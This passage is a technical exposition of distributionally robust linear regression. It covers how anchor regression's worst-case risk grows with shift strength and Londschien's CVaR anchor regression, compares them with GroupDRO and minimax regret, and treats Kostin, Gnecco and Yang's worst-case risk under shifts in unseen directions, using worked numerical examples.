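For a fixed predictor, $W(b^\gamma)$ and $T(b^\gamma)$ are constants, so the worst-case risk is a straight line in $s$, with no jump or change of slope at $s = \gamma$. A modeller can estimate both constants from the training data and report the whole line instead of its value at one shift strength. Since $s$ scales squared lengths, a shift twice as long as planned corresponds to $s = 4\gamma$.

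The slope $T(b^\gamma)$ falls, or at least never rises, as $\gamma$ increases. To see this, take $\gamma < \gamma'$. Each predictor minimises its own objective, so

$$W(b^{\gamma}) + \gamma\,T(b^{\gamma}) \le W(b^{\gamma'}) + \gamma\,T(b^{\gamma'}), \qquad W(b^{\gamma'}) + \gamma'\,T(b^{\gamma'}) \le W(b^{\gamma}) + \gamma'\,T(b^{\gamma}) .$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives $(\gamma' - \gamma)\big(T(b^{\gamma'}) - T(b^{\gamma})\big) \le 0$. The first inequality then implies $W(b^{\gamma'}) \ge W(b^{\gamma})$, so a flatter line has a higher risk at $s = 0$.

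Small errors in the planned strength cost very little. The best predictor for strength $s$ is $b^s$, and because $R_s$ is quadratic in $b$, the excess risk of $b^\gamma$ over it is

$$R_s(b^\gamma) - R_s(b^s) = (b^\gamma - b^s)^\top (W_{XX} + s\,T_{XX})(b^\gamma - b^s) .$$

Near $s = \gamma$, the difference between the two coefficient vectors is roughly proportional to $s - \gamma$, so the excess grows roughly as $(s - \gamma)^2$.

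A slope of zero would mean full protection against shifts of any size in the seen directions. At a finite $\gamma > 0$, the slope can be zero only if the coefficients are anchor stable. If the penalty is zero at $b^\gamma$, it is at its minimum, so its derivative vanishes there. The derivative of $W$ must then vanish too, so the same vector minimises both terms. Without anchor stability, the slope can approach zero only as $\gamma \to \infty$, and only if the projectability condition holds. In the earlier example of three hospitals whose means do not lie on a line through the origin, the slope never falls below 0.5.

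### Where the causal coefficient overtakes

In the two-hospital example, with one covariate and a causal coefficient of 1, let $d = b^\gamma - 1 = 2/(\gamma+2)$ be the distance of the fitted coefficient from the causal one. Its risk in a hospital with a fixed shift $t$ is

$$d^2(t^2 + 2) - 4d + 5 .$$

With a single covariate, the worst fixed shift of strength $s$ has $t^2 = s$, so the same formula gives the worst-case risk at each strength.

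| Predictor | Coefficient | Slope $d^2$ | Risk at $s = 0$ | Risk at $s = 5$ | Risk at $s = 20$ | Causal coefficient better beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0$ | 2 | 1 | 3.00 | 8.00 | 23.00 | $s = 2$ |
| $\gamma = 1$ (OLS) | 1.67 | 0.44 | 3.22 | 5.44 | 12.11 | $s = 4$ |
| $\gamma = 5$ | 1.29 | 0.08 | 4.02 | 4.43 | 5.65 | $s = 12$ |
| $\gamma = 20$ | 1.09 | 0.01 | 4.65 | 4.69 | 4.82 | $s = 42$ |
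| Causal | 1 | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | |

If the true strength is 20, four times the planned strength of 5, the shift is about 4.5 units, compared with 1 unit in training. The predictor fitted at $\gamma = 5$ then has a risk of 5.65, and the lowest possible risk is 4.82. The predictor is now slightly worse than the causal coefficient, which has a risk of 5, but still much better than OLS, which has a risk of 12.11.

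Rothenhäusler and colleagues plot the risk of the $\gamma = 5$ predictor against the size of the shift and note that the causal coefficient eventually does better. The formula shows where. The fitted predictor has a risk below 5 as long as $d^2(t^2+2) < 4d$. Dividing by $d^2$ and inserting $4/d = 2(\gamma+2)$ gives

$$t^2 < 2\gamma + 2 .$$

The guarantee covers only shifts of size $t$ with $t^2 \le \gamma$. At $\gamma = 5$, it covers shifts up to 2.24, but the predictor still predicts better than the causal coefficient for shifts up to 3.46.

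Something similar holds with any number of covariates, provided that the anchor acts only on them. Let $\Delta = \beta^* - b^\gamma$. Inserting $\Sigma_{\eta\xi} = -(\gamma T_{XX} + \Sigma_\eta)\Delta$, which follows from the formula for $b^\gamma$, into the robust risk gives

$$R_s(b^\gamma) - \sigma_\xi^2 = (s - 2\gamma)\,\Delta^\top T_{XX}\Delta - \Delta^\top\Sigma_\eta\Delta .$$

The right-hand side is never positive for $s \le 2\gamma$. Since $\sigma_\xi^2$ is the risk of the causal coefficient, the anchor predictor's worst-case risk is no higher than the causal coefficient's for shifts up to twice the planned strength, or about 1.4 times the planned length. The second term extends this range when the covariates vary a lot within environments.

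If the hospitals also differ in nursing, or in anything else that directly affects the response, the worst-case risk is still linear in $s$. But the causal coefficient's risk then also rises with $s$, so the comparison above no longer applies.

### The cost of planning for too much

Fitting at $\gamma = 20$ almost removes the dependence on the shift, but the risk in an unshifted hospital is then 4.65, when 3 is possible. In the example, the excess over the best predictor for strength $s$ is

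$$(s+2)\Big(d - \frac{2}{s+2}\Big)^2 = \frac{4(s-\gamma)^2}{(\gamma+2)^2(s+2)} .$$

The excess is 0.83 if the modeller plans for a strength of 5 and the true strength is 20, and 0.27 if those values are swapped. With a planned strength of 5 and a true strength of 6, it is only 0.01. If the modeller plans for too weak a shift, the excess grows without limit as the true strength $s$ increases. If the modeller plans for too strong a shift, the excess is at most $4/(s+2)$, the excess of the causal coefficient, which is never more than 2.

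This comparison seems to favour a large $\gamma$ because it includes only the most strongly shifted hospital. In every hospital with a shift below about 2.9 units, the predictor fitted at $\gamma = 5$ has a lower risk than the one fitted at $\gamma = 20$, by up to 0.63.

### How the average shift shapes the robustness set

With several covariates, $\gamma$ sets only the size of the robustness set, and the training shifts determine its shape. Suppose the anchors are environment labels that act only on the covariates, and let $\delta_e$ be the shift in training environment $e$, measured from the overall average. As in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, the bound on test shifts is then $\gamma$ times

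$$T_{XX} = \sum_e w_e\,\delta_e\delta_e^\top .$$

When $T_{XX}$ has an inverse, a fixed shift $v$ satisfies $vv^\top \preceq \gamma T_{XX}$ exactly when

$$v^\top T_{XX}^{-1}v \le \gamma .$$

The tolerated shifts form an ellipsoid whose axes point along the eigenvectors of $T_{XX}$. The half-length of each axis is $\sqrt{\gamma\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the corresponding eigenvalue, so raising $\gamma$ stretches all the axes by the same factor.

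To cover the shift of training environment $e$, the strength has to be at least $\gamma_e = \delta_e^\top T_{XX}^{-1}\delta_e$. The average of these values over the training data is

$$\sum_e w_e\gamma_e = \mathrm{trace}\big(T_{XX}^{-1}T_{XX}\big) = d ,$$

the number of covariates. If twenty covariates shift, the hospitals in the training data therefore need a strength of 20 on average to lie inside the ellipsoid, and the set for $\gamma = 1$ omits many shifts that have already occurred. An uncovered hospital need not have poor predictions, because the risk depends only on the part of its shift along $\beta^* - b$. But $\gamma = 1$ doesn't mean "shifts like those in training" when there are many covariates.

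Rare shifts can require the largest values of $\gamma$, because each shift is weighted in $T_{XX}$ by the hospital's share of the data. In the least favourable case $\gamma_e$ equals $1/w_e - 1$, so covering a hospital with 1% of the patients can require $\gamma = 99$. The ellipsoid is then about ten times as long as at $\gamma = 1$ in every direction, including those in which no hospital shifted far.

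One remedy is to use more than one strength parameter. Shen and colleagues propose DRIG-A+, a version of their method that replaces $\gamma$ with a matrix of parameters. It requires data from the test environment, including a small sample with known responses. CVaR anchor regression, which Londschien proposed in 2026, needs only the training data.

### Penalising the worst environments

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a term from finance for the average loss in the worst cases. For a fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the CVaR of the squared mean residuals $\mu_e(b)^2$ is their average over the worst $\alpha$-fraction of the training data, counting whole environments from the worst downwards and, if necessary, part of the last one. As a formula,

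$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mu_e(b)^2\big) = \max_q \sum_e q_e\,\mu_e(b)^2, \qquad \text{with}\quad \sum_e q_e = 1,\quad 0 \le q_e \le \frac{w_e}{\alpha} .$$

The weights $q_e$ can exceed an environment's share of the data by a factor of up to $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a hospital with 5% of the patients can receive half the weight. CVaR anchor regression minimises

$$\sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2(b) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mu_e(b)^2\big) .$$

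At $\alpha = 1$ the only permitted weights are $q_e = w_e$, and the method reduces to ordinary anchor regression. Lowering $\alpha$ changes only the penalty, so the residual variances keep their original weights $w_e$.

Londschien proves that for every predictor $b$ this objective equals the largest risk over the set

$$C_{\alpha,\gamma} = \bigcup_q\Big\{v : vv^\top \preceq \gamma\sum_e q_e\,\delta_e\delta_e^\top\Big\} ,$$

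where $q$ runs over the permitted weights. The proof adds one step to the proof for anchor regression. For a fixed $q$, the earlier argument with $\sum_e q_e\delta_e\delta_e^\top$ in place of $T_{XX}$ shows that the worst-case risk over one ellipsoid is $\sum_e w_e\sigma_e^2(b) + \gamma\sum_e q_e\mu_e(b)^2$. The largest risk over the union of the ellipsoids is the largest of these values, and maximising over $q$ turns the last sum into the CVaR. The general theorem also covers random shifts, continuous anchors, and anchors that act on the response or the hidden variables.

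The union contains the ordinary ellipsoid for strength $\gamma$ and lies inside the one for strength $\gamma/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is no larger than the share of the smallest environment, every set of weights that sums to 1 is allowed. The union is then the convex hull of the training shifts and their negatives (the smallest convex set that contains them), scaled by $\sqrt\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$ it is the smallest symmetric convex set that contains every training shift. The symmetry comes from squaring the mean residuals. A predictor protected against a glucose level 3 units above average is therefore also protected against one 3 units below, even if no hospital had low glucose.

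### A worked example with a rare shift

Londschien's first example has two covariates, neither of which causes the response. Two hidden variables affect everything:

$$X = \delta_e + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = H_1 + H_2 + \varepsilon_Y .$$

All components of $H$ and $\varepsilon_X$ are independent standard normal variables. In the common environments, which make up 90% of the training data, the shift is $(1, 0)$ or $(-1, 0)$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ has variance 2. In the rare environments, the shift is $(0, 3)$ or $(0, -3)$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ has variance 1.

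The second moment of the shifts is $0.9 \cdot 1 = 0.9$ along the first covariate and $0.1 \cdot 9 = 0.9$ along the second, so $T_{XX} = 0.9\,I$ and the ellipsoid is a disc. Its shape does not reflect that the second covariate shifts rarely but far. Covering the rare shift requires $\gamma \ge 9/0.9 = 10$. At $\gamma = 10$ the disc has a radius of 3, so it also includes shifts of 3 units in the first covariate, which never moved by more than 1.

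With $\alpha = 0.1$, the rare environments can receive any weight $q$ from 0 to 1. At $\gamma = 1$ each $q$ strictly between 0 and 1 gives an ellipse,

$$\frac{v_1^2}{1-q} + \frac{v_2^2}{9q} \le 1 .$$

For a given shift, minimizing the left-hand side over $q$ gives $(|v_1| + |v_2|/3)^2$, so the union of the ellipses is the diamond $|v_1| + |v_2|/3 \le 1$. Its corners are the four training shifts, and its area is 6, compared with about 28 for the disc. The rare shift is covered at $\gamma = 1$ instead of 10.

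For a coefficient vector $b$, the risk is $(1-b_1)^2 + b_1^2 + (1-b_2)^2 + b_2^2$ plus the variance of $\varepsilon_Y$ and the squared mean residual, which is $b_1^2$ in the common environments and $9b_2^2$ in the rare ones. Minimising the different objectives gives these values:

| Method | Coefficients | Risk in common environments | Risk in rare environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | (0.34, 0.34) | 3.22 | 3.17 |
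| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 5$ | (0.15, 0.15) | 3.50 | 2.69 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 10$ | (0.09, 0.09) | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ | (0.41, 0.14) | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| Anchor regression with equal weights, $\gamma = 2$ | (0.33, 0.09) | 3.50 | 2.46 |

CVaR anchor regression has a lower risk than anchor regression with $\gamma = 10$ in both kinds of environment. Ordinary anchor regression has a risk of at least 2.69 in the rare environments for every $\gamma$, because it shrinks both coefficients by the same amount. The CVaR version shrinks mainly the second coefficient, so it can still use the confounding through the first.

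The last row of the table suggests that some of this gain may not require a new method. If the data come from four environments, two common and two rare, weighting them equally in the penalty changes the second moment to $\mathrm{diag}(0.5, 4.5)$. At $\gamma = 2$ the robustness set is then an ellipse with half-axes of 1 and 3, which covers all the training shifts and fits them much better than the disc. The risks are only slightly higher than those of CVaR anchor regression. But equal weighting works here only because half of the environments are rare. With eighteen common hospitals and two rare ones, all of the same size, equal weighting would change nothing, while the tail average would still pick out the two rare ones.

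As in ordinary anchor regression, the guarantee averages the noise over the training data. The minimum of the CVaR objective is 3.35, but the common environments, which have above-average noise, have a risk of 3.45.

### When the tail average does not help

The improvement depends on the distribution of the shifts. Suppose it is elliptical, as the normal distribution is. With mean zero, this means that the shift has the same distribution along every direction, apart from its scale. The squared mean residuals then also have the same distribution for every predictor up to a scale factor, and Londschien shows that

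$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big((P_Ar_b)^2\big) = c_\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_Ar_b)^2\big]$$

for a constant $c_\alpha$ between 1 and $1/\alpha$ that doesn't depend on $b$. CVaR anchor regression with strength $\gamma$ is therefore the same as ordinary anchor regression with strength $\gamma c_\alpha$. For normal shifts and $\alpha = 0.1$ the constant is about 4.4. A modeller with such data gains nothing at the population level from the extra parameter.

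The same is true of any linear model with a single covariate if the anchor acts only on that covariate. The mean residual is then $(\beta^* - b)$ times the shift, so changing $b$ only rescales the mean residual. In the two-hospital example the squared shifts are all equal, and $\alpha$ has no effect.

A tail average also uses fewer environments than an ordinary average, which makes the estimate more variable. Londschien derives the large-sample variance for a model with one covariate, one hidden variable and a normally distributed anchor. Multiplied by the sample size, the variance at $\gamma = 1$ rises from about 0.56 at $\alpha = 1$ to about 0.87 at $\alpha = 0.1$. Most of this increase comes from the stronger effective penalty, since ordinary anchor regression with $\gamma = 4.4$, which has the same population coefficient as the tail average at $\alpha = 0.1$, has a variance of about 0.86.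 In this model, averaging over the tail adds little further variance, at least down to $\alpha = 0.1$, but it has no benefit over ordinary anchor regression with the matching $\gamma$.

Londschien also simulates three models in which the tail average does improve the population risk: the example above, a model in which the response causes the covariates, and one in which the true relationship is cubic. The simulations use 500 repetitions and training samples of 100 to 10,000 observations. The cubic model has no hidden confounder and the same noise everywhere, so the benefit comes from fitting a straight line to a curve. With about 1,000 or more observations, smaller values of $\alpha$ lowered both the median and the 90th percentile of the test risk in all three models. With fewer, a smaller $\alpha$ sometimes raised the risk in the second model. The simulations cover only values of $\alpha$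 and shift patterns chosen to illustrate the method, so they give little evidence of how often real environments have the rare, large shifts the method needs.

### Comparison with the worst-group approach

A more familiar way to protect rare environments is group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), which minimises the largest risk over a set of predefined groups. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues point out in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) that its test distributions come from those groups. Since the risk of a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, no mixture has a higher risk than the worst single group.

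GroupDRO minimises the largest value of $\sigma_e^2(b) + \mu_e(b)^2$ across environments. If the noise has mean zero and the same covariance matrix in every environment, then $\sigma_e^2(b)$ is the same for all of them, and the worst environment is the one with the largest squared mean residual. Londschien proves that GroupDRO then agrees with CVaR anchor regression at $\gamma = 1$ and very small $\alpha$, so it has the same exact guarantee over the convex hull of the training shifts and their negatives. But GroupDRO has no parameter like $\gamma$, so a modeller who expects shifts larger than those in training cannot increase the protection.

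When the noise differs between environments, the two methods can produce very different predictors. In the worked example, GroupDRO gives coefficients of about $(0.34, 0.35)$, almost the OLS solution, and a risk of 3.21 in both kinds of environment. It gives the rare environments about 9% of the weight, slightly less than their share of the data, because the common environments have more noise, which no predictor can remove. If the rare shift doubled to 6 units in a new environment with the same noise as the rare ones, the GroupDRO predictor would have a risk of 6.57, compared with 2.96 for CVaR anchor regression at $\gamma = 1$.

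*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows the same effect with an even simpler problem. The task is to estimate the means of two distributions with a single number. One distribution always gives 0.1, and the other gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the only candidates are 0.3 and 0.6, their worst-case risks are 0.29 and 0.26, so minimising the larger risk selects 0.6. But 0.25 of the risk under the second distribution is unavoidable noise. Compared with 0.3, 0.6 is much farther from the first mean and only slightly closer to the second.

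Their remedy is to minimise the largest regret, the difference between a predictor's risk in an environment and the lowest risk any available predictor could have there. The largest regret is 0.03 for the number 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) likewise contrasts regret with GroupDRO, which does not subtract each group's unavoidable risk. In an experiment with celebrity photographs, the regret-based method of *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) improved on GroupDRO when the groups had different amounts of noise. Without such differences, it did slightly worse than GroupDRO, even at minimising regret. In Londschien's example, minimax regret gives risks of about 3.34 in the common environments and 2.59 in the rare ones, between the results of GroupDRO and CVaR anchor regression.

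Minimax regret also has drawbacks. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with two environments, where the lowest achievable risks are 0 in the first and 0.4 in the second. One predictor has risks of 0.5 in the first and 0.9 in the second, while another has risks of just over 0.5 in the first and exactly 0.4 in the second. Minimax regret selects the first predictor because its risk is slightly lower in the first environment, even though its risk is much higher in the second. Minimising the larger risk selects the second predictor, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice.

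Subtracting a fixed reference also removes only the part of the noise that is the same for every predictor. If one hospital measures heart rate less precisely, the extra residual variance depends on the heart-rate coefficient, so subtracting the lowest achievable risk, or any other fixed number, does not cancel it. Londschien's second example has three kinds of environment, including one with a noisier covariate and one with a large mean shift. Minimising the CVaR of the total risks puts extra weight on the noisy environments and performs worse than ordinary anchor regression in the other two kinds.

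Whether noisy environments should receive less attention depends on the purpose. In the worked example, GroupDRO makes the largest risk as small as possible, at 3.21, while CVaR anchor regression has a risk of 3.45 in the common environments. GroupDRO suits a hospital group that has promised a maximum error at each of its existing sites, whatever the source of the error. CVaR anchor regression is better if the score will be used at new hospitals, where shifts may be larger than those in training.

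## Shifts in directions the training data did not show

Anchor regression and its CVaR version protect only against shifts in directions in which the training environments differed. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* works out the best guarantee possible when the test environment also shifts in other directions.

### Causal coefficients that fit the training data equally well

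If one training environment, labelled 0, has no shift, the moment equation used earlier to check the premises becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[X_eY_e] - \mathbb{E}[X_0Y_0] = \mathbb{E}[A_eA_e^\top]\,\beta^* .$$

Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the span of the columns of all the matrices $\mathbb{E}[A_eA_e^\top]$. The vectors in $\mathcal{S}$ are the seen directions, and those in its orthogonal complement $\mathcal{S}^\perp$ are the unseen directions. The equations determine $\beta^{\mathcal S}$, the projection of $\beta^*$ onto $\mathcal{S}$, but do not constrain the component of $\beta^*$ in $\mathcal{S}^\perp$, because $\mathbb{E}[A_eA_e^\top]\,\alpha = 0$ for every $\alpha$ in $\mathcal{S}^\perp$.

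Other features of the training data cannot fill the gap. No training shift has a component along $\alpha$, so $X_e^\top\alpha = \eta^\top\alpha$, and therefore

$$Y_e = X_e^\top\beta^* + \xi = X_e^\top(\beta^* + \alpha) + (\xi - \eta^\top\alpha) .$$

The right-hand side is another additive shift model, with causal coefficient $\beta^* + \alpha$ and response noise $\xi - \eta^\top\alpha$. It satisfies all the premises and generates the same training distributions, whether or not the noise is Gaussian. The training distributions therefore determine $\beta^*$ only up to a set of possible values, which is called partial identification.

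To describe the whole set, start from the model whose causal coefficient is $\beta^{\mathcal S}$. Call its response noise $\xi^{\mathcal S}$, and let $\Sigma_{\eta\xi}^{\mathcal S}$ be the vector of covariances between $\eta$ and $\xi^{\mathcal S}$. The training data determine this vector, which equals $\Sigma_{\eta\xi} + \Sigma_\eta(\beta^* - \beta^{\mathcal S})$. (The paper's main text has a misprint in this formula, but the proof in its appendix has the correct version.) The models that fit are then those with

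$$\text{causal coefficient } \beta^{\mathcal S} + \alpha, \qquad \text{noise covariance } \Sigma_{\eta\xi}^{\mathcal S} - \Sigma_\eta\alpha, \qquad \alpha \in \mathcal{S}^\perp,$$

and with the variance of the response noise adjusted to match. In the heart-rate example, where only glucose shifted in training, the two versions with causal coefficients $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.5)$ both belong to this set. So does $(1, a)$ for any other number $a$, with noise covariance $(2 - a,\ 2 - 2a)$.

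As with instrumental variables, determining all of $\beta^*$ from pure mean shifts takes $d$ linearly independent ones.

### Why seen directions cause no difficulty

Let $M$ again bound the second moment of the test shift. Inserting the model with parameter $\alpha$ into the formula for the robust predictor gives

$$b_M(\alpha) = \beta^{\mathcal S} + (M + \Sigma_\eta)^{-1}\Sigma_{\eta\xi}^{\mathcal S} + (M + \Sigma_\eta)^{-1}M\alpha .$$

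If $M$ allows shifts only in seen directions, then $M\alpha = 0$ and the last term is zero. This is why anchor regression returned the same predictor for both versions of the heart-rate example.

If $M$ includes an unseen direction, the last term remains. The earlier predictor for $M = 4I$, $(1.29, 0.29)$, was based on a causal coefficient of $(1, 0)$. If the causal coefficient is instead $(1, 0.5)$, the robust predictor is about $(1.23, 0.63)$. The training data do not determine whether heart rate should have a weight of 0.29 or 0.63.

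### The worst-case robust risk

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang split the bound on the test shift into two parts,

$$\mathbb{E}[AA^\top] \preceq \gamma M_{\text{seen}} + \gamma' RR^\top .$$

The positive semidefinite matrix $M_{\text{seen}}$, for example the second moment of the training shifts, contains only seen directions, and $\gamma$ is its strength as before. The columns of $R$ are orthonormal vectors in $\mathcal{S}^\perp$. They span the unseen directions in which the modeller thinks the test environment may shift, which need not be all the unseen directions. The matrix $RR^\top$ projects onto these directions, and the unseen strength $\gamma'$ bounds the mean square of the shift along each of them.

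They then define the worst-case robust risk of a predictor $b$ as its largest robust risk over all the models that fit the training data. This would be infinite for every $b$ if $\alpha$ could be arbitrarily long, so they also assume a known constant $C$ with $\|\beta^*\| \le C$. Since $\beta^{\mathcal S}$ and $\alpha$ are orthogonal, the assumption limits the length of $\alpha$ to

$$C_{\ker} = \sqrt{C^2 - \|\beta^{\mathcal S}\|^2} ,$$

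the largest length that the undetermined part of the causal coefficient can have.

Under the model with parameter $\alpha$, the prediction error in the test environment is

$$Y - X^\top b = A^\top(\beta^{\mathcal S} + \alpha - b) + \big[\eta^\top(\beta^{\mathcal S} - b) + \xi^{\mathcal S}\big] .$$

The bracket does not contain $\alpha$. Its mean square is the risk of $b$ in the unshifted environment, $R_0(b)$, which the training data determine. The shift contributes at most $(\beta^{\mathcal S} + \alpha - b)^\top(\gamma M_{\text{seen}} + \gamma'RR^\top)(\beta^{\mathcal S} + \alpha - b)$. Because $M_{\text{seen}}\alpha = 0$ and $R^\top\beta^{\mathcal S} = 0$, the robust risk under this model simplifies to

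$$R_0(b) + \gamma(\beta^{\mathcal S} - b)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(\beta^{\mathcal S} - b) + \gamma'\|R^\top(\alpha - b)\|^2 .$$

The last term is largest when $\alpha$ has length $C_{\ker}$ and points in the opposite direction to $RR^\top b$. The worst-case robust risk is therefore

$$R_{\text{wc}}(b) = R_0(b) + \gamma(\beta^{\mathcal S} - b)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(\beta^{\mathcal S} - b) + \gamma'\big(C_{\ker} + \|R^\top b\|\big)^2 .$$

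The first two terms make up the robust risk under seen shifts, which anchor regression minimises when $M_{\text{seen}}$ is the second moment of the training mean shifts. The third term accounts for shifts in unseen directions. A unit shift in such a direction can move the response by up to $C_{\ker}$ and the prediction by up to $\|R^\top b\|$, and in the worst case the two move in opposite directions.

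If every training environment is shifted, one can choose any of them as the reference and measure all shifts relative to it, but the test environment must then be a shifted version of that reference. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang recommend choosing a reference environment whose covariates vary little.

### Linear growth and the point where the predictor gives up

For a fixed predictor, the worst-case robust risk is linear in $\gamma'$ with slope $(C_{\ker} + \|R^\top b\|)^2$. The slope is at least $C_{\ker}^2$ for every $b$, so even the best predictor's risk grows without limit as new shifts become stronger. In seen directions the minimax risk levels off because a predictor can match the causal coefficient there, but in unseen directions that coefficient is unknown.

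At each $\gamma'$, the lowest achievable risk is the minimum over all these lines. This minimum starts with the same slope as the anchor regression line, so anchor regression is close to optimal when unseen shifts are very weak. As $\gamma'$ grows, the slope falls until it reaches $C_{\ker}^2$.

The slope reaches $C_{\ker}^2$ at a finite $\gamma'$ because the norm in the penalty has a kink at zero. Raising $\|R^\top b\|$ from 0 to a small number $r$ adds about $2\gamma'C_{\ker}r$ to the penalty. The other two terms can also fall in proportion to $r$, but by a factor that does not depend on $\gamma'$. Once $\gamma'$ is large enough, any use of the unseen directions raises the penalty by more than it lowers the other two terms.

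The exact threshold follows from this comparison. Let $b_0$ minimise the first two terms among predictors with $R^\top b = 0$. It is optimal exactly when

$$\gamma' \ge \frac{\big\|R^\top\big(\Sigma_{\eta\xi}^{\mathcal S} - \Sigma_\eta(b_0 - \beta^{\mathcal S})\big)\big\|}{C_{\ker}} .$$

In the unshifted environment, the numerator is the length of the covariance between the residual of $b_0$ and the covariates' unseen components, so it measures how much useful information $b_0$ leaves unused.

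Beyond the threshold, if the only unseen direction in $R$ is a single covariate, the best predictor omits that covariate and fits anchor regression to the others. If the direction mixes covariates, the best predictor need not omit any of them. For example, suppose glucose and blood pressure always rose together by equal amounts in training, so that the unseen direction is a rise in one with an equal fall in the other. The condition $R^\top b = 0$ then requires equal weights on the two covariates.

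### A case with two covariates

Let the covariates be glucose and blood pressure, with $\Sigma_\eta = I$. Only glucose shifted in training. The determined part of the causal coefficient is $\beta^{\mathcal S} = (1, 0)$, the corresponding noise covariance is $\Sigma_{\eta\xi}^{\mathcal S} = (1, 1)$, and $C_{\ker} = 0.5$. The models that fit have causal coefficients $(1, a)$ with $a$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. In each, patients in the unshifted hospital with one more unit of blood pressure are on average one unit sicker, but the models differ in how much of that unit blood pressure causes.

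The terms of the worst-case robust risk that contain the second coefficient are

$$b_2^2 - 2b_2 + \gamma'(0.5 + |b_2|)^2 ,$$

and they are smallest at

$$b_2 = \frac{1 - 0.5\gamma'}{1 + \gamma'} \quad\text{for } \gamma' \le 2, \qquad b_2 = 0 \quad\text{for } \gamma' \ge 2 .$$

Anchor regression keeps $b_2 = 1$ at every strength $\gamma$, because its penalty acts only on glucose. The table includes only these terms and leaves out the rest of the risk, so its values can be negative.

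| Unseen strength $\gamma'$ | Best $b_2$ | Best predictor | Anchor regression, $b_2 = 1$ | Blood pressure ignored, $b_2 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

A model without blood pressure has a lower worst-case risk than anchor regression once $\gamma'$ exceeds 0.5, a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations.

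Kostin, Gnecco and Yang state a simpler threshold,

$$\gamma'_{\text{th}} = \frac{(\kappa + 1)\,\|RR^\top\Sigma_{\eta\xi}^{\mathcal S}\|}{C_{\ker}} ,$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_\eta$. Here it equals $2 \cdot 1/0.5 = 4$. They obtain it from an upper bound, so it is sufficient in this example but not sharp: the best predictor already ignores blood pressure from $\gamma' = 2$.

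When the covariates are correlated, the simpler formula can also give a threshold that is too small. If the two noises in the example instead have a correlation of 0.5, with $\Sigma_{\eta\xi}^{\mathcal S} = (1, 0)$ and $\gamma M_{\text{seen}} = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$, the formula gives a threshold of 0, but the exact condition gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the best predictor gives blood pressure a negative weight, which removes some of the noise in glucose. The exact condition is easy to compute and seems safer to use.

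### When all the test shifts are new

In the closed form $b^\gamma = \beta^{\mathcal S} + (\Sigma_\eta + \gamma M_{\text{seen}})^{-1}\Sigma_{\eta\xi}^{\mathcal S}$, the strength $\gamma$ multiplies a matrix that contains only seen directions. If the covariate noise in seen directions is uncorrelated with the noise in unseen ones, changing $\gamma$ does not change $R^\top b^\gamma$. OLS is the case $\gamma = 1$, so its worst-case risk then grows with $\gamma'$ at the same rate as anchor regression's at any other strength. In the two-covariate example, this slope is $(0.5 + 1)^2 = 2.25$ for every $\gamma$, compared with 0.25 for the best predictor beyond the threshold.

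If the test environment shifts only in new directions, anchor regression with a large $\gamma$ has a higher total risk than OLS, because it gives up some accuracy to protect against glucose shifts that do not occur.

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang do not require uncorrelated noise when they state that the growth rates are equal, but with correlated noise the rates are only approximately equal, and the rate for OLS can be lower. In the heart-rate example, the noise in the two covariates is correlated. OLS gives heart rate a weight of 0.80, anchor regression with $\gamma = 4$ gives it 0.91, and the weight tends to 1 as $\gamma$ grows. With $C_{\ker} = 0.5$, the slopes for these three weights are 1.69, 1.99 and 2.25. Stronger protection against glucose shifts thus makes the predictor more vulnerable to heart-rate shifts.

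### A simulation built to be adversarial

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang checked the theory on simulated Gaussian data with 15 covariates and seven training environments. One environment had no shift and the other six each had a random mean shift of length 1, so the training shifts covered six of the 15 directions. They drew a random causal coefficient of length 10, kept its component in the seen directions, and replaced the rest with a vector pointing opposite to $\Sigma_\eta^{-1}\Sigma_{\eta\xi}$, the direction in which confounding biases a regression. Both the old and new coefficients are consistent with the same training distributions.

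The test shifts combined a seen part, with $\gamma$ fixed at 40, and an unseen part in two of the nine remaining directions, with $\gamma'$ between 0 and 2. The errors of all the methods rose linearly in $\gamma'$, but much more steeply for OLS and anchor regression than for the predictor that minimises an estimate of $R_{\text{wc}}$. That predictor's error stayed close to the theoretical lower bound.

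The experiment confirms the formula and shows that one can estimate the predictor from finite samples. It does not show how often the problem is this severe, because it uses a causal coefficient chosen to be unfavourable. All the methods received the correct seen strength, and the new method also received the correct $\gamma'$, which nobody would know in an application.

### Gene knockdowns

The test on real data uses gene activity measured in single K562 cells, in which Replogle and colleagues suppressed one gene at a time. Suppressing a gene shifts its activity and that of the genes it influences, so each suppressed gene defines an environment. The data contain 162,751 cells and 622 genes. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang kept the 28 genes that are always active in untreated cells and predicted each one from the three others most strongly related to it, selected with the lasso.

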